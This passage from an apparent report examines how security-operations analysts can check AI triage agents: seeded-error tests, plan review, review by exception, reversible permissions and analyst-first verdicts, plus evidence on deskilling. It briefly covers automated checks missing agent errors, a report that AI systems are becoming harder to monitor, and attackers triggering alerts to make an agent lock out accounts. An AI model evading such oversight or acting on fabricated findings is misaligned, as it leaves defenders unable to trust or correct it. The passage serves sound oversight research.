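So the problem of attention is a serious objection to courses and warnings, but a weaker one to regular testing. If an analyst investigates well in practice exercises but keeps missing errors on shift, more instruction is unlikely to help, and the team will at least know it must change something else.

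### A program the evidence would support

A SOC could build its training around old alerts from its own network. It would keep the raw logs and the agent's full record for each alert, and an experienced analyst would plant an error in some of the records. The errors should vary. For example, the agent might dismiss an attack after searching the wrong hour, name the wrong device owner, or report a finding that no log supports. Practice on one kind of failure may not carry over to another, so the training needs to include plenty of wrongly dismissed attacks.

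In some sessions, analysts would first see only the alert and the logs. They would record their own verdict, then open the agent's report and make a final decision. When the agent's verdict is wrong, comparing the analyst's first verdict with the final decision helps show what went wrong.

| Analyst's own verdict | Final decision | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The analyst caught the error |
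| Right | Wrong | The agent's report changed the analyst's mind |
| Wrong | Wrong | The analyst lacked the skill or local knowledge, or didn't look carefully enough |
| Wrong | Right | Something in the report exposed the error |

Analysts who are often in the second row need practice defending a conclusion when a well-written report contradicts it. Those who are often in the third row may need ordinary investigation training, which knowledge about AI will not replace.

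The evidence for having analysts give their verdict before seeing the agent's is only indirect. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which slow, deliberate thinking made people less likely to settle on the first suggestion they saw. Everyone in the West Point comparison answered before receiving advice, so that study can't show whether the order helped. If analysts see the agent's verdict first in their daily work, some training sessions should use that order too, so that they practice the situation they will face.

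After each case, whether or not it contained an error, the analyst would learn the right answer and see the log entries that support it.

The best session length is mostly a guess. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew, but students in a study by Reichenbach and colleagues kept checking steadily for two hours. A team could start with one-hour sessions and compare catch rates between the first and second halves.

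The team would then retest everyone after one and three months, using new cases and at least one kind of error that nobody had practiced. If the catch rate rises only for familiar errors, the analysts have learned to catch those errors but have not developed a general habit of checking. Mixing some test cases into the live queue would also reduce the chance that people do well only because they know they are being tested.

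### How many seeded errors a test needs

Suppose a manager wants to distinguish analysts who catch 80 percent of an agent's errors from analysts who catch 50 percent. If an analyst catches each error with probability *p*, the chance of catching exactly *k* out of *n* is

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* errors from *n*. Adding up these chances from the pass mark to *n* gives the probability of passing.

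| Seeded errors | Pass mark | A 50% analyst passes | An 80% analyst passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 19% | 74% |
| 10 | 8 | 5% | 68% |
| 18 | 13 | 5% | 87% |
| 23 | 16 | 5% | 93% |

A test with five errors is too short, because nearly one in five of the weaker analysts would pass and a quarter of the stronger ones would fail. A test needs at least 18 errors to pass at most 5 percent of the weaker group and at least 80 percent of the stronger one. Even with 18 errors, if all eight analysts on a team had a true catch rate of 80 percent, about one would fail by chance, so analysts who fail should be retested before anyone loses a job. An analyst with a true catch rate of 65 percent would pass about a third of the time.

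The time this takes depends on where the errors are. In a separate exercise with one error in every 20 records, an analyst would have to review 360 records to see 18 errors, which would take 60 hours at ten minutes each. Putting an error in every fifth record would cut the time to 15 hours, but errors would then be so common that the result would probably overstate the analyst's ability.

Planting the errors in live work avoids most of the extra review time, because the analyst has to review the other records anyway. An analyst who reviews 15 verdicts a day reviews 975 in a quarter with 65 working days. Eighteen planted errors would make up about one in 54 of these and add only three hours of work. The team would have to reveal each planted error as soon as the analyst decides, so that nobody isolates a real machine because of an invented attack.

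To find out whether the training worked, the team can combine its analysts' results. Detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50 to 80 percent by the usual statistical standards takes at least 39 seeded errors before the training and 39 equally difficult ones after it, or five per analyst each time in a team of eight. Detecting a rise from 50 to 52 percent, a gain about as small as the one in the phishing trial, would take roughly 9,800 seeded errors in each round.

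## Whether redesigning the work makes checking easier

Where more training doesn't help, a team can redesign the work by changing what the agent shows analysts, when it shows it, and what it may do before anyone reviews it. Researchers have tried several of these changes, and people usually found the new arrangement faster or clearer. There is much less evidence that they also caught more errors.

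### Evidence in a form analysts already used

Only one of the redesigns ran in a working SOC. Banstola and colleagues spent about fourteen months in the university's SOC. For the last four months, they let experienced analysts choose whether to use the Companion on live tickets. Six analysts used it, and three of them handled 100 of the 108 tickets the researchers examined.

At first, the Companion reported its lookups as text. The text was correct, but analysts hardly used it, and one insisted on repeating every query by hand. In their own reports, analysts had always attached screenshots from the SIEM and the reputation services, so the researchers had the software capture each page it consulted and attach the image to the draft. Analysts used the Companion on three tickets in the four weeks before this change and on 105 in the nine weeks after. They kept at least some of the screenshots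 in 90 percent of those 105 tickets.

Screenshots help because a separate program took them, so an analyst could see at a glance that a reputation service had returned the result and the language model hadn't invented it. But a screenshot can't show that the lookup was the right one. When the Companion made its one clear error of judgment, it had looked up a malware sample that the alert mentioned only as background, so a screenshot of that page would have been genuine but irrelevant. Screenshots also can't show what was in a log that the agent never opened.

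Analysts could also rewrite the Companion's system prompt, the standing instructions that set the order of its lookups, when it drops a line of inquiry and how it lays out the report. They kept several named versions and switched between them. Some analysts preferred to research every outside address first, while others identified the device first and stopped once the traffic had an innocent explanation.

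More of the draft reached the final report when analysts had written the instructions themselves, with a median similarity between the two texts of 98.2 percent, compared with 69.8 percent under the original instructions. But a version in which the researchers changed only the report's layout reached 94.2 percent. Analysts chose which version to use, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the gain came from how the report read rather than from a better investigation. Personal instructions also carry a risk, because an agent that follows an analyst's own routine will tend to stop where the analyst would have, which makes it less likely to find what that analyst overlooks.

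### What reuse measures

Analysts reused some or all of the Companion's text on 98 of the 108 tickets (91 percent), but they kept its verdict on 67 percent of tickets and its recommendation on 69 percent. On 34 tickets, they deleted its proposed action and recommended none, usually while keeping most of the evidence. These changes are some evidence that analysts weren't rubber-stamping the Companion's output.

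However, nearly all of the analysts' changes made the alert less serious. Analysts filed a more serious verdict than the Companion's on only two tickets. The published counts imply that the Companion had called both uncertain, and that analysts agreed with all 38 of its benign verdicts. Any missed attack would be among those 38 tickets, which nobody investigated a second time.

Banstola and colleagues therefore report only errors that somebody noticed. These include the invented web address and the mistaken malware finding. On 12 tickets, analysts also filled in details that the Companion's tools had failed to retrieve, and on five they removed fragments of its instructions that had leaked into the draft. The researchers suggest hiring independent analysts to redo some tickets, which could also turn up errors that the first analysts missed. Until someone does that, the 91 percent reuse rate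 doesn't show what share of the errors analysts catch.

The time savings are also uncertain. The SOC had no record of how long tickets took by hand, so the researchers asked the analysts.

| Analyst | Median time per ticket with the Companion | Own estimate of time by hand | Own estimate of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes | Half |
| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new kind of ticket | 40% |
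| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex | 10 minutes |

From these figures, Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved its heaviest users 30 to 50 percent of their time. The measured times include interruptions, so the real saving could be larger. But people often misjudge how long their work takes, and the analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion. A5's times show a saving only if most of those tickets were complex. Checking less also saves time, and that effect can't be separated in the data from faster evidence gathering. A2 said the tool left more time for analysis, and later said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

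### Better displays of finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft that measured whether people noticed errors. The studies tested ways of displaying the work of Magentic-UI, Microsoft's experimental agent for using websites. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were somewhat familiar with agents.

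The first study used the existing display, which lists every step with summaries in between. Participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the correct answer. Participants found the list of steps long and repetitive, and several had doubts about how the agent was working but decided not to check.

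The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's process, a short text linked each claim to a screenshot, and a specification listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognized wrong answers 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the specification. The tasks differed between summaries, which may explain some of the gap, but participants' comments suggest another reason. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. An agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a page during one of them. In a SOC, "checked the reputation, searched the logs, identified the owner" would look sensible even if the agent had searched the wrong hour.

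For the third study, the researchers built an interface that marked each requirement in the specification as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary display. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows of the table are calculated from the researchers' published averages.

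| | Ordinary display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognized | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to recognize a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught 54 percent of wrong answers with both displays. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants rejecting two fewer correct answers. They recognized wrong answers about 15 percent faster with the new interface, but with so few people this could be chance. The increase in confidence after a miss is only slightly better established, but it is the most worrying result because a confident reviewer has less reason to ask a colleague or open another log.

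The green check marks may explain some of that confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface marked it as met too. A SOC could avoid part of this problem by having ordinary software set the marks from the raw results. For example, the software would mark a search that returned nothing as "unknown", which would draw attention to the empty searches that often come before a wrongly dismissed attack.

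### Taking part while the agent works

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, argue that better displays of finished work are the wrong remedy, because by the time a person sees the result, later steps have built on the early mistakes. Their spreadsheet agent, PISTA, stops whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each stop the user sees the formula and the reason for it, and can ask questions, correct that step alone or try an alternative without losing the original. It doesn't stop for minor operations, because people in an earlier test found too many small steps tiresome.

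Sixteen people, most of them graduate students, did one financial task with PISTA and another with a version that finished the job and then summarized it. They understood the agent's work better with PISTA. Their explanations of what it had done and why contained an average of 4.4 relevant points, compared with 2.9 for the other version. They also felt more in control with PISTA and made corrections with prompts less than half as long.

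The results for errors are weaker. Participants met 53 percent of the task requirements with PISTA and 50 percent without it, and the average number of issues found per session was 2.12 with it and 1.75 without. The tool itself had flagged some of those issues. The researchers don't report how many errors there were to find, so the share that was caught is unknown. Sabouri and colleagues regard the participants' greater trust in PISTA as a benefit. But participants failed to meet nearly half of the requirements, and one said that trusting PISTA more made thorough checking feel less necessary.

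In both studies, people felt better informed, but their results did not clearly improve. Taking part in the work still lets a person stop a mistake before the agent acts on it, which a display of finished work cannot do. However, someone has to be there while the agent works. A spreadsheet user has one task and wants it done well, while an analyst may have a hundred alerts, and stopping several times in each would use up much of the time saved by reading a single report.

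### A proposal to disable an account

Four changes to the work are more practical for a SOC, and an example can show how they differ. Suppose a finance employee signs in from home and, an hour later, from a country where the organization has no office. An agent investigates, concludes that someone has stolen the password and proposes disabling the account.

The agent may be right, but if the employee is using a VPN, a service that routes internet traffic through another location, the agent would lock out someone who has done nothing wrong. It could also mistake a thief's sign-in for VPN use and close the alert.

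### Reviewing the plan

In the first design, the agent writes a plan and an analyst approves all of it before the agent starts. For the account, the plan might be to compare the two devices, check whether the employee passed the second login step, look for new mail-forwarding rules, and disable the account if two of these look suspicious. The analyst makes one decision instead of a dozen. The analyst can also notice missing steps, which an approval prompt for a single step doesn't show. For example, an analyst who knows that finance staff use a VPN could see that the plan doesn't include a check for one.

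Claude Code's users refuse plans far more often than single actions, but a refusal doesn't show that the plan was bad. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people improve plans. In the study, 248 people recruited online used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a trip. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could step in while it worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

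Editing helped with one flawed plan, which had combined two payments into a single step so that the agent made only one of them. Between 10 and 13 percent of participants who could edit the plan got that task right, and none of the others did. But people also edited plans that were already good, and made them worse on average. On one such task, 89 to 95 percent succeeded with the agent's original plan and 75 to 82 percent with plans they could edit. Many participants trusted the flawed plans, and editing made the work more mentally demanding. Participants also deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them, although a reviewer would need to add a step to repair an omission.

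Analysts know more about alerts than these participants knew about planning, so they may edit better. A team should still be careful about letting the agent refine its own plan before an analyst sees it. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, found signs that this raises people's trust without making them better at judging the plan.

An agent can also carry out a correct plan badly. On another of the six tasks, the plan was correct but the agent usually chose the wrong itinerary. Only 3 to 6 percent of attempts succeeded when the agent worked alone, compared with 22 to 23 percent when people could step in. In the account example, an analyst might approve "check the VPN records", and the agent might then search the wrong day's records. The analyst therefore also needs to review the results before the agent disables anything.

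### Review by exception

A rule that sends only exceptions to an analyst might let the agent disable an ordinary account on its own but require review of any proposal that involves an administrator, an executive or more than three people at once. The rule also needs to cover alerts that the agent proposes to close.

A team can derive a rule for closures from the costs of the two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack. Closing the alert then has an expected cost of *p* × (cost of a missed attack), and sending it to an analyst has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm). Sending it is the cheaper choice when

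*p* ≥ cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, simulate alert triage using recorded network traffic and no human analysts. They assume that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so an analyst should see every alert with at least a 9 percent chance of being an attack (1 ÷ 11). A common default threshold of 50 percent would close many of those alerts. They add a safety rule that sends an analyst any alert with a probability of 45 to 55 percent, reasoning that the system is unsure about it. But the 9 percent threshold already sends those alerts to an analyst, so the safety rule has no effect. A useful safety rule would cover alerts just below 9 percent.

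The main objection to review by exception is that people never see what the automated check misses. If the agent attributes the thief's sign-in to a VPN and gives it a 2 percent chance of being an attack, no analyst sees it, and the team doesn't learn that the check has failed.

Supporters of review by exception can reply that people miss many of the problems they are shown. In Anthropic's test, the automated check stopped 89 percent of dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, and Microsoft's analysts accepted the agent's verdict on nearly half of the attacks it had marked harmless. These results are a good argument for not sending everything to people. They don't answer the objection, because the analysts caught the rest of those attacks, which they would not have seen under review by exception. Checking a random sample of closed alerts would at least show the team how often the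 agent closes real attacks.

The checks may also get less reliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Permissions limited to reversible actions

A third approach is to assume the agent will make mistakes and limit the damage they can do. The agent can take reversible actions on its own but needs a person's approval for irreversible ones, as in Magentic-UI. The Companion's read-only tools were a stricter version of this approach.

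In the account case, the agent could end the employee's current sessions and require a new login with a second factor. An employee who was just using a VPN loses a minute, while a thief who has only the password is locked out before any analyst has read the alert. This speed is an advantage on a thinly staffed night shift. Disabling the account is also reversible but disrupts more work while it lasts, and deleting the account may permanently destroy records. The team should have the agent save the account's previous settings before changing anything. It should also limit how many accounts the agent can disable in an hour, so that an attacker can't deliberately set off alerts to make it lock out the whole finance department.

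A mistaken action can be reversed only if someone notices it. A wrongly disabled account is usually noticed quickly because the employee can't log in and calls the help desk. A wrongly closed alert doesn't prompt a call, so an attacker could read an employee's email for weeks. Software can reopen the ticket in a second, but it can't undo the attacker's access during those weeks. Limits on permissions therefore work well against harmful actions but do very little about missed attacks.

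When an agent needs approval, a yes-or-no choice may not be enough. Four participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to be able to offer an alternative. An analyst who thinks disabling an account is excessive should be able to choose "end the sessions and call the employee" instead.

### The analyst's verdict first

In the last design, the analyst looks at the two sign-ins, the devices and the VPN records and writes "stolen" or "not stolen" before opening the agent's proposal. If the two verdicts differ, a second analyst looks at the case. The agent's verdict can't influence the analyst's first judgment, though the analyst may still change it after seeing the proposal.

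The closest study in alert triage is small and doesn't directly compare judging an alert before and after seeing the AI's verdict. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025), 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students classified simulated alerts. They changed their first judgment after reading an AI system's explanation in 12 to 23 percent of cases, depending on the style of explanation. Accuracy was 65 percent when the system showed only its confidence, and 82 percent when people could also open a written reason. The study had no group that saw the AI's verdict before deciding, and it doesn't report how many of the changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Rajhans works for the security company Palo Alto Networks.

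Analysts may also dislike working this way. Sabouri and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which making people think before they accepted AI advice reduced overreliance, but participants preferred the easier systems, even though they did worse with them. Analysts who are given the choice may turn the feature off.

Analysts might keep most of the time an agent saves them even if they decide each case before seeing its verdict. Banstola and colleagues observed that analysts spent most of their time copying values between systems and waiting for results, and only a small part on judgment. An agent could collect the evidence, attach the screenshots and hide its verdict until the analyst has written one. The agent would still have some influence, because it would choose which evidence the analyst sees. If it never retrieved the VPN records, both verdicts could be wrong for the same reason. Nobody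 appears to have tested this arrangement. A SOC could do so by planting errors and hiding the agent's verdict on half of the cases.

### Skills that each design still needs

None of the four designs removes the need for people who can investigate, but they need different skills from different people.

| Design | Skills it still needs | Mistake about the account that could get through |
|---|---|---|
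| Plan review | Knowing in advance which records would distinguish a thief from a traveling employee, and noticing when one is missing from the plan | The agent searches the right records for the wrong day |
| Review by exception | Setting the rule, auditing a sample of closed alerts, and investigating the unusual cases that remain | The agent attributes the thief's sign-in to a VPN |
| Reversible permissions | Knowing what each action would disrupt in this organization, and restoring access quickly | The agent does nothing because it sees no attack |
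| Analyst's verdict first | Reaching a verdict from raw evidence, and defending it against a well-written report | The agent never retrieves the record that matters |

A team could use several of these changes on the same alert. The agent might immediately end the sessions and gather the evidence, and an analyst who hasn't seen the agent's verdict might then decide whether to disable the account. If the agent proposed closing the alert instead, the rule for closures and the random sample would determine whether anyone looked at it.

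Review by exception is the most demanding of the four for the individual analyst, because it removes the easy alerts and leaves the ones that neither the agent nor the check could settle. The researchers at the university gave access to the Companion only to analysts whom the SOC's managers judged more experienced, so that fewer of its mistakes would go unnoticed. All of these analysts had worked there for at least six months. The researchers set this limit even though the Companion was read-only and analysts made every decision.

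## Whether new analysts will still learn the skills that checking needs

The analysts who tried the Companion already had practice working tickets by hand. An analyst who joins after an agent has taken over the tickets may never get that practice, but will still have to check the agent's work.

### The argument and its origin

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns that if AI does all the basic vulnerability scanning, ticket triage and log analysis, the industry will destroy the training grounds for its future senior experts. In steps, the argument is:

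1. Analysts learn judgment by triaging many ordinary alerts.
2. Agents are taking over that work.
3. Checking agents requires that judgment.
4. Therefore, unless new analysts get their practice some other way, SOCs will run short of people who can check agents.

Bainbridge (1983) described most of this problem long before language models. *Ironies of Automation* is about operators who monitor automated industrial processes and step in when something goes wrong. She argued that automation can add to operators' problems instead of removing them. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, so operators lose their routine practice and also get the hardest tasks. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her first irony, that the human contribution becomes more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced. Bainbridge also saw that the first people to monitor an automated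 plant had usually run it by hand, while later operators would not have that experience. SOCs are at a similar point now, because their senior analysts learned triage before agents could do it.

The best-supported claim is that checking needs this judgment. Programmers in the Singapore study mostly missed silent defects because they had not run a test that would expose them, and the university's analysts caught the Companion's errors through ordinary investigation. But these findings don't show that people can acquire that judgment only by triaging alerts.

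### What ordinary alerts teach

According to *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* (Zorz, 2026), junior analysts have usually learned by working the same phishing lure dozens of times, until they know what normal looks like and notice when something is different. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much practice it takes. Medicine has such measurements. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which trainee doctors found more growths in the bowel after they had done more than 140 supervised examinations. Without a similar figure for alerts, a SOC can't tell whether a new analyst needs to work 200 or 5,000.

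Triage also has a weakness as training. Few people recheck closed alerts, so a junior analyst who wrongly closes one may never find out. Real attacks are also rare. At the supercomputing center in Illinois, about one alert in 10,000 was connected to a successful attack. If alerts reached an analyst in that proportion, someone who triaged 50 a day would see a successful attack about once every 200 working days. After a year, that analyst would know a lot about harmless activity on one network but would have learned very little about successful attacks.

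### Surveys on entry-level work

In ISC2's May 2026 survey, 56 percent of respondents said AI had reduced the need for entry-level positions over the past year, and 12 percent said it had increased the need. But 53 percent believed AI was creating new kinds of entry-level roles. Both could be true if employers want fewer beginners and want them to do different work.

Respondents split almost evenly on whether AI had reduced hands-on learning at their own workplace, with 37 percent saying it had and 36 percent saying it had not. When asked whether AI had reduced the need for foundational security skills, 26 percent agreed and 62 percent disagreed. These answers may partly reflect how people feel about their own jobs. Among respondents whose stress had fallen because of AI, 59 percent expected AI to create entry-level opportunities, compared with 46 percent of those whose stress had risen.

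The workforce study by SANS and GIAC calls the disruption of the junior pipeline "an emerging hypothesis", which is about right. Its most quoted figure is that 32 percent of organizations have reduced SOC and security analyst roles. However, that figure comes from a chart whose title refers to AI changing the tasks in a role, which is very different from cutting the role. The chart supposedly covers only organizations that reported changes, yet 39 percent of them answered "none". On a separate question, only 16 percent named reduced headcount as a main effect of AI, while 49 percent named less time spent on manual analysis.

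SANS also draws two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. In one chapter, it writes that the data suggest a shift in how people build skills and "not a closure of the pipeline". In a later chapter, it writes that AI is eliminating the foundation of career progression. The survey supports the first conclusion. At the report's launch, SANS chief executive James Lyne said that telling people AI will replace junior staff could cause a shortage of experts later, even if the prediction is false.

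The survey closest to SOC work comes from Swimlane, which sells AI automation to security teams and promotes it in press releases such as *87% of Security Teams Have AI*. In August and September 2026, it surveyed 500 security workers and leaders in the US and UK, all at organizations that already used AI. *SOC staff generally pleased with AI’s impact, but worries remain* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 62 percent said AI was helping them develop their skills and 24 percent said it was limiting them. Swimlane benefits from the positive figure, so the negative one is perhaps more believable. Both figures include leaders, many of whom learned triage years ago.

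Ninety-two percent of people who said AI helped their skills were more satisfied with their work, and so were 91 percent of those who said it held them back. A manager therefore can't tell whether junior analysts are becoming better investigators from hearing that they like the new tools.

Nearly half of Swimlane's respondents expected the profession to become harder to enter, according to *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026). Thirty-seven percent expected higher requirements for entry-level roles, and 10 percent expected fewer chances for juniors to gain experience. Another 41 percent expected new specialist roles in overseeing and validating AI. Ninety-two percent were confident that they could identify an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation, but the analysts Bono tested caught about half of them.

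### What employers are advertising

Job advertisements show what employers ask for, but not why. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* reports the AI Workforce Consortium's figures for the G7 countries in the six months to March 2026.

| Cybersecurity postings | Growth in the six months to March 2026 | Share of all postings |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.5% | 100% |
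| With a senior title | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| With a junior title | 5.9% | 0.7% |

Junior postings grew after falling slightly in the previous six months, but they grew more slowly than the market as a whole. The table leaves out most of the market because more than nine in ten postings had neither kind of title. Postings for SOC analysts made up 12 percent of the total, and some of those jobs may be open to beginners.

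Employers may also want senior people for reasons that have little to do with AI. SANS links part of the demand to new regulations that require specialists. In the same study, only 7 percent of organizations said they had not hired anyone at entry level, although the question didn't specify a time period. Agents are probably taking over some of the work that juniors used to do, but there is little evidence so far that this has stopped employers from hiring juniors.

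### Skill loss among endoscopists

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centers that introduced an AI system for marking suspicious growths on the screen. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centers used the system only on some days, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before it was introduced with those from the three months after.

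The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 unaided examinations before the system was introduced and in 22.4 percent of 648 unaided examinations afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the decline is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The decline remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

However, AI may not be the cause. Patients weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, and Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

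Pedersen and colleagues found no such decline in a trial in Norway. Thirteen doctors, seven of them relatively inexperienced, did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI system, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
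| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI system, but neither group's unaided performance afterwards differed significantly from its starting level. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline among the Polish doctors may be temporary, since they were still using AI on other days during the period when researchers measured their unaided work.

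The two results also conflict less than they seem to. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian confidence interval includes a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent, close to what the Polish study found. The beginners' last phase came about 17 months after their first, and they might have improved over that time without any AI. If so, "no change" could mean that they learned less with AI than they would have without it. The trial can't show whether this happened because it had no group that never used AI.

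Both studies apply only loosely to alert triage. Spotting a growth on a screen is a visual task that takes seconds, while judging an alert means deciding which logs to search and interpreting the results. The doctors also performed every examination themselves, with the AI system flagging possible growths. An agent that carries out a whole investigation leaves an analyst much less to practice, so the effect in a SOC could be larger. The Polish doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, so their results are more relevant to senior analysts losing skills than to juniors who never acquired them.

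### Weaker learning among programmers

An experiment on programmers comes closer to the junior analyst's situation. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 people who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use an AI chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

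Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research, reports that the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the unaided group 67 percent. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code and are the part of the quiz most like checking an agent. Shen and Tamkin think the unaided group learned more because it ran into more errors and had to resolve them.

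How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write the code | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
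| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows did as well as the group without AI, averaging about 69 percent. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for more explanations may have been more able or more curious to begin with.

An analyst who lets an agent investigate an unfamiliar kind of alert is much like the programmers who had the assistant write all the code. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents than with a chat assistant, because people don't even have to think about how to phrase their questions. But the programmers were experienced and learning one new tool, so they were more like an analyst learning a new log system than a beginner learning the whole job. The quiz came straight after the tasks, and participants were told to work as fast as they could. An employer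 who gives new analysts time to ask questions might get better results.

### The missing test on analysts

No published experiment appears to have measured whether security analysts who work with an agent become better or worse at triage without it. Bono's trial had the right participants, but it measured how well they classified emails with the agent's help, not what they could do later without help.

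In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) argues that the same gap exists in other occupations. Usage data show what people produce with AI, while controlled studies measure what they can do without it, but only in small groups. Fan proposes linking the two kinds of evidence and varying whether the AI gives people answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of their own attempt.

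A study in SOCs could randomly assign new analysts to work with or without an agent for six months, then give them all the same alerts to investigate by hand. Detecting an effect as large as the one seen in the programmers would take about 30 analysts in each group. Few SOCs hire that many beginners, but a large security provider or several universities together could run the study.

### The case that juniors will learn as well or better

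Routine triage may not be worth saving. D3 Security, a vendor of security automation, tells analysts in a career guide that AI is taking over the work that burns them out and leaving the work that builds a career. This claim helps D3 sell its products, but analysts have made similar complaints. Muncaster cites a 2025 survey by another vendor, Abnormal AI, in which 73 percent of analysts said manual or reactive tasks were stalling their career growth. Much of the manual work at the university SOC, such as copying values between systems, also teaches very little after the first week.

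A good agent could also help teach junior analysts. A junior can ask it as many times as needed why it searched a particular log, while a senior analyst on a busy shift may not have time to explain even once. A junior who reviews 30 finished investigations a day will also see more kinds of alert than one who completes 15 by hand. The experience of the programmers who questioned the assistant about its code suggests that learning from an agent can work.

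But they learned by asking questions, and reviewing doesn't require any. An analyst can approve 30 reports without asking about any of them, especially if the team counts closed tickets. The agent's explanation may also be wrong, and beginners are the least able to tell. Reviewing can probably replace some hand triage as a way to learn, as long as junior analysts have to work something out before seeing the answer.

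### Ways to replace the lost practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or having them practice on a simulator if that was impractical. Security teams are considering much the same remedies.

Having new analysts regularly work without AI may take less time away from other work than it seems. In the earlier example, a 20-minute alert took an average of 16.6 minutes with an agent's help, so an analyst with five usable hours would finish 15 alerts by hand instead of 18. One such day every two weeks would give a new analyst roughly 350 alerts a year. The loss of time is much greater if the agent normally closes harmless alerts without review, because nobody would otherwise have spent any time on them.

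The evidence that practicing without AI preserves skill is not encouraging. The Polish doctors still did 47 percent of their colonoscopies without AI after the system arrived, so if AI caused their decline, working unaided nearly half the time did not prevent it. People may also cheat. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 percent of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. A SOC should switch the agent off for practice alerts instead of asking analysts to ignore it.

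Simulated incidents can let junior analysts practice on successful attacks, which might turn up once a year in ordinary work, and then see the right answer. In the SANS study, 31 percent of organizations already used cyber ranges (simulated networks for practice) or hacking competitions to validate skills. SANS didn't measure whether people who practice this way do better on live alerts. As Bainbridge noted, nobody can simulate a fault they don't know about. Practicing on old incidents from the team's own network would at least teach juniors about that network.

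SANS says structured mentoring and job rotations bring the highest return, but gives no figures. Only 30 percent of the organizations it surveyed offered formal mentoring, and 21 percent offered apprenticeships. Coker reports that the AI Workforce Consortium also recommends apprenticeships. The best evidence for supervised practice again comes from medicine, where trainees' detection improved after 140 examinations. The main drawback of supervised practice is that it takes up the time of senior analysts, whom employers find hardest to hire.

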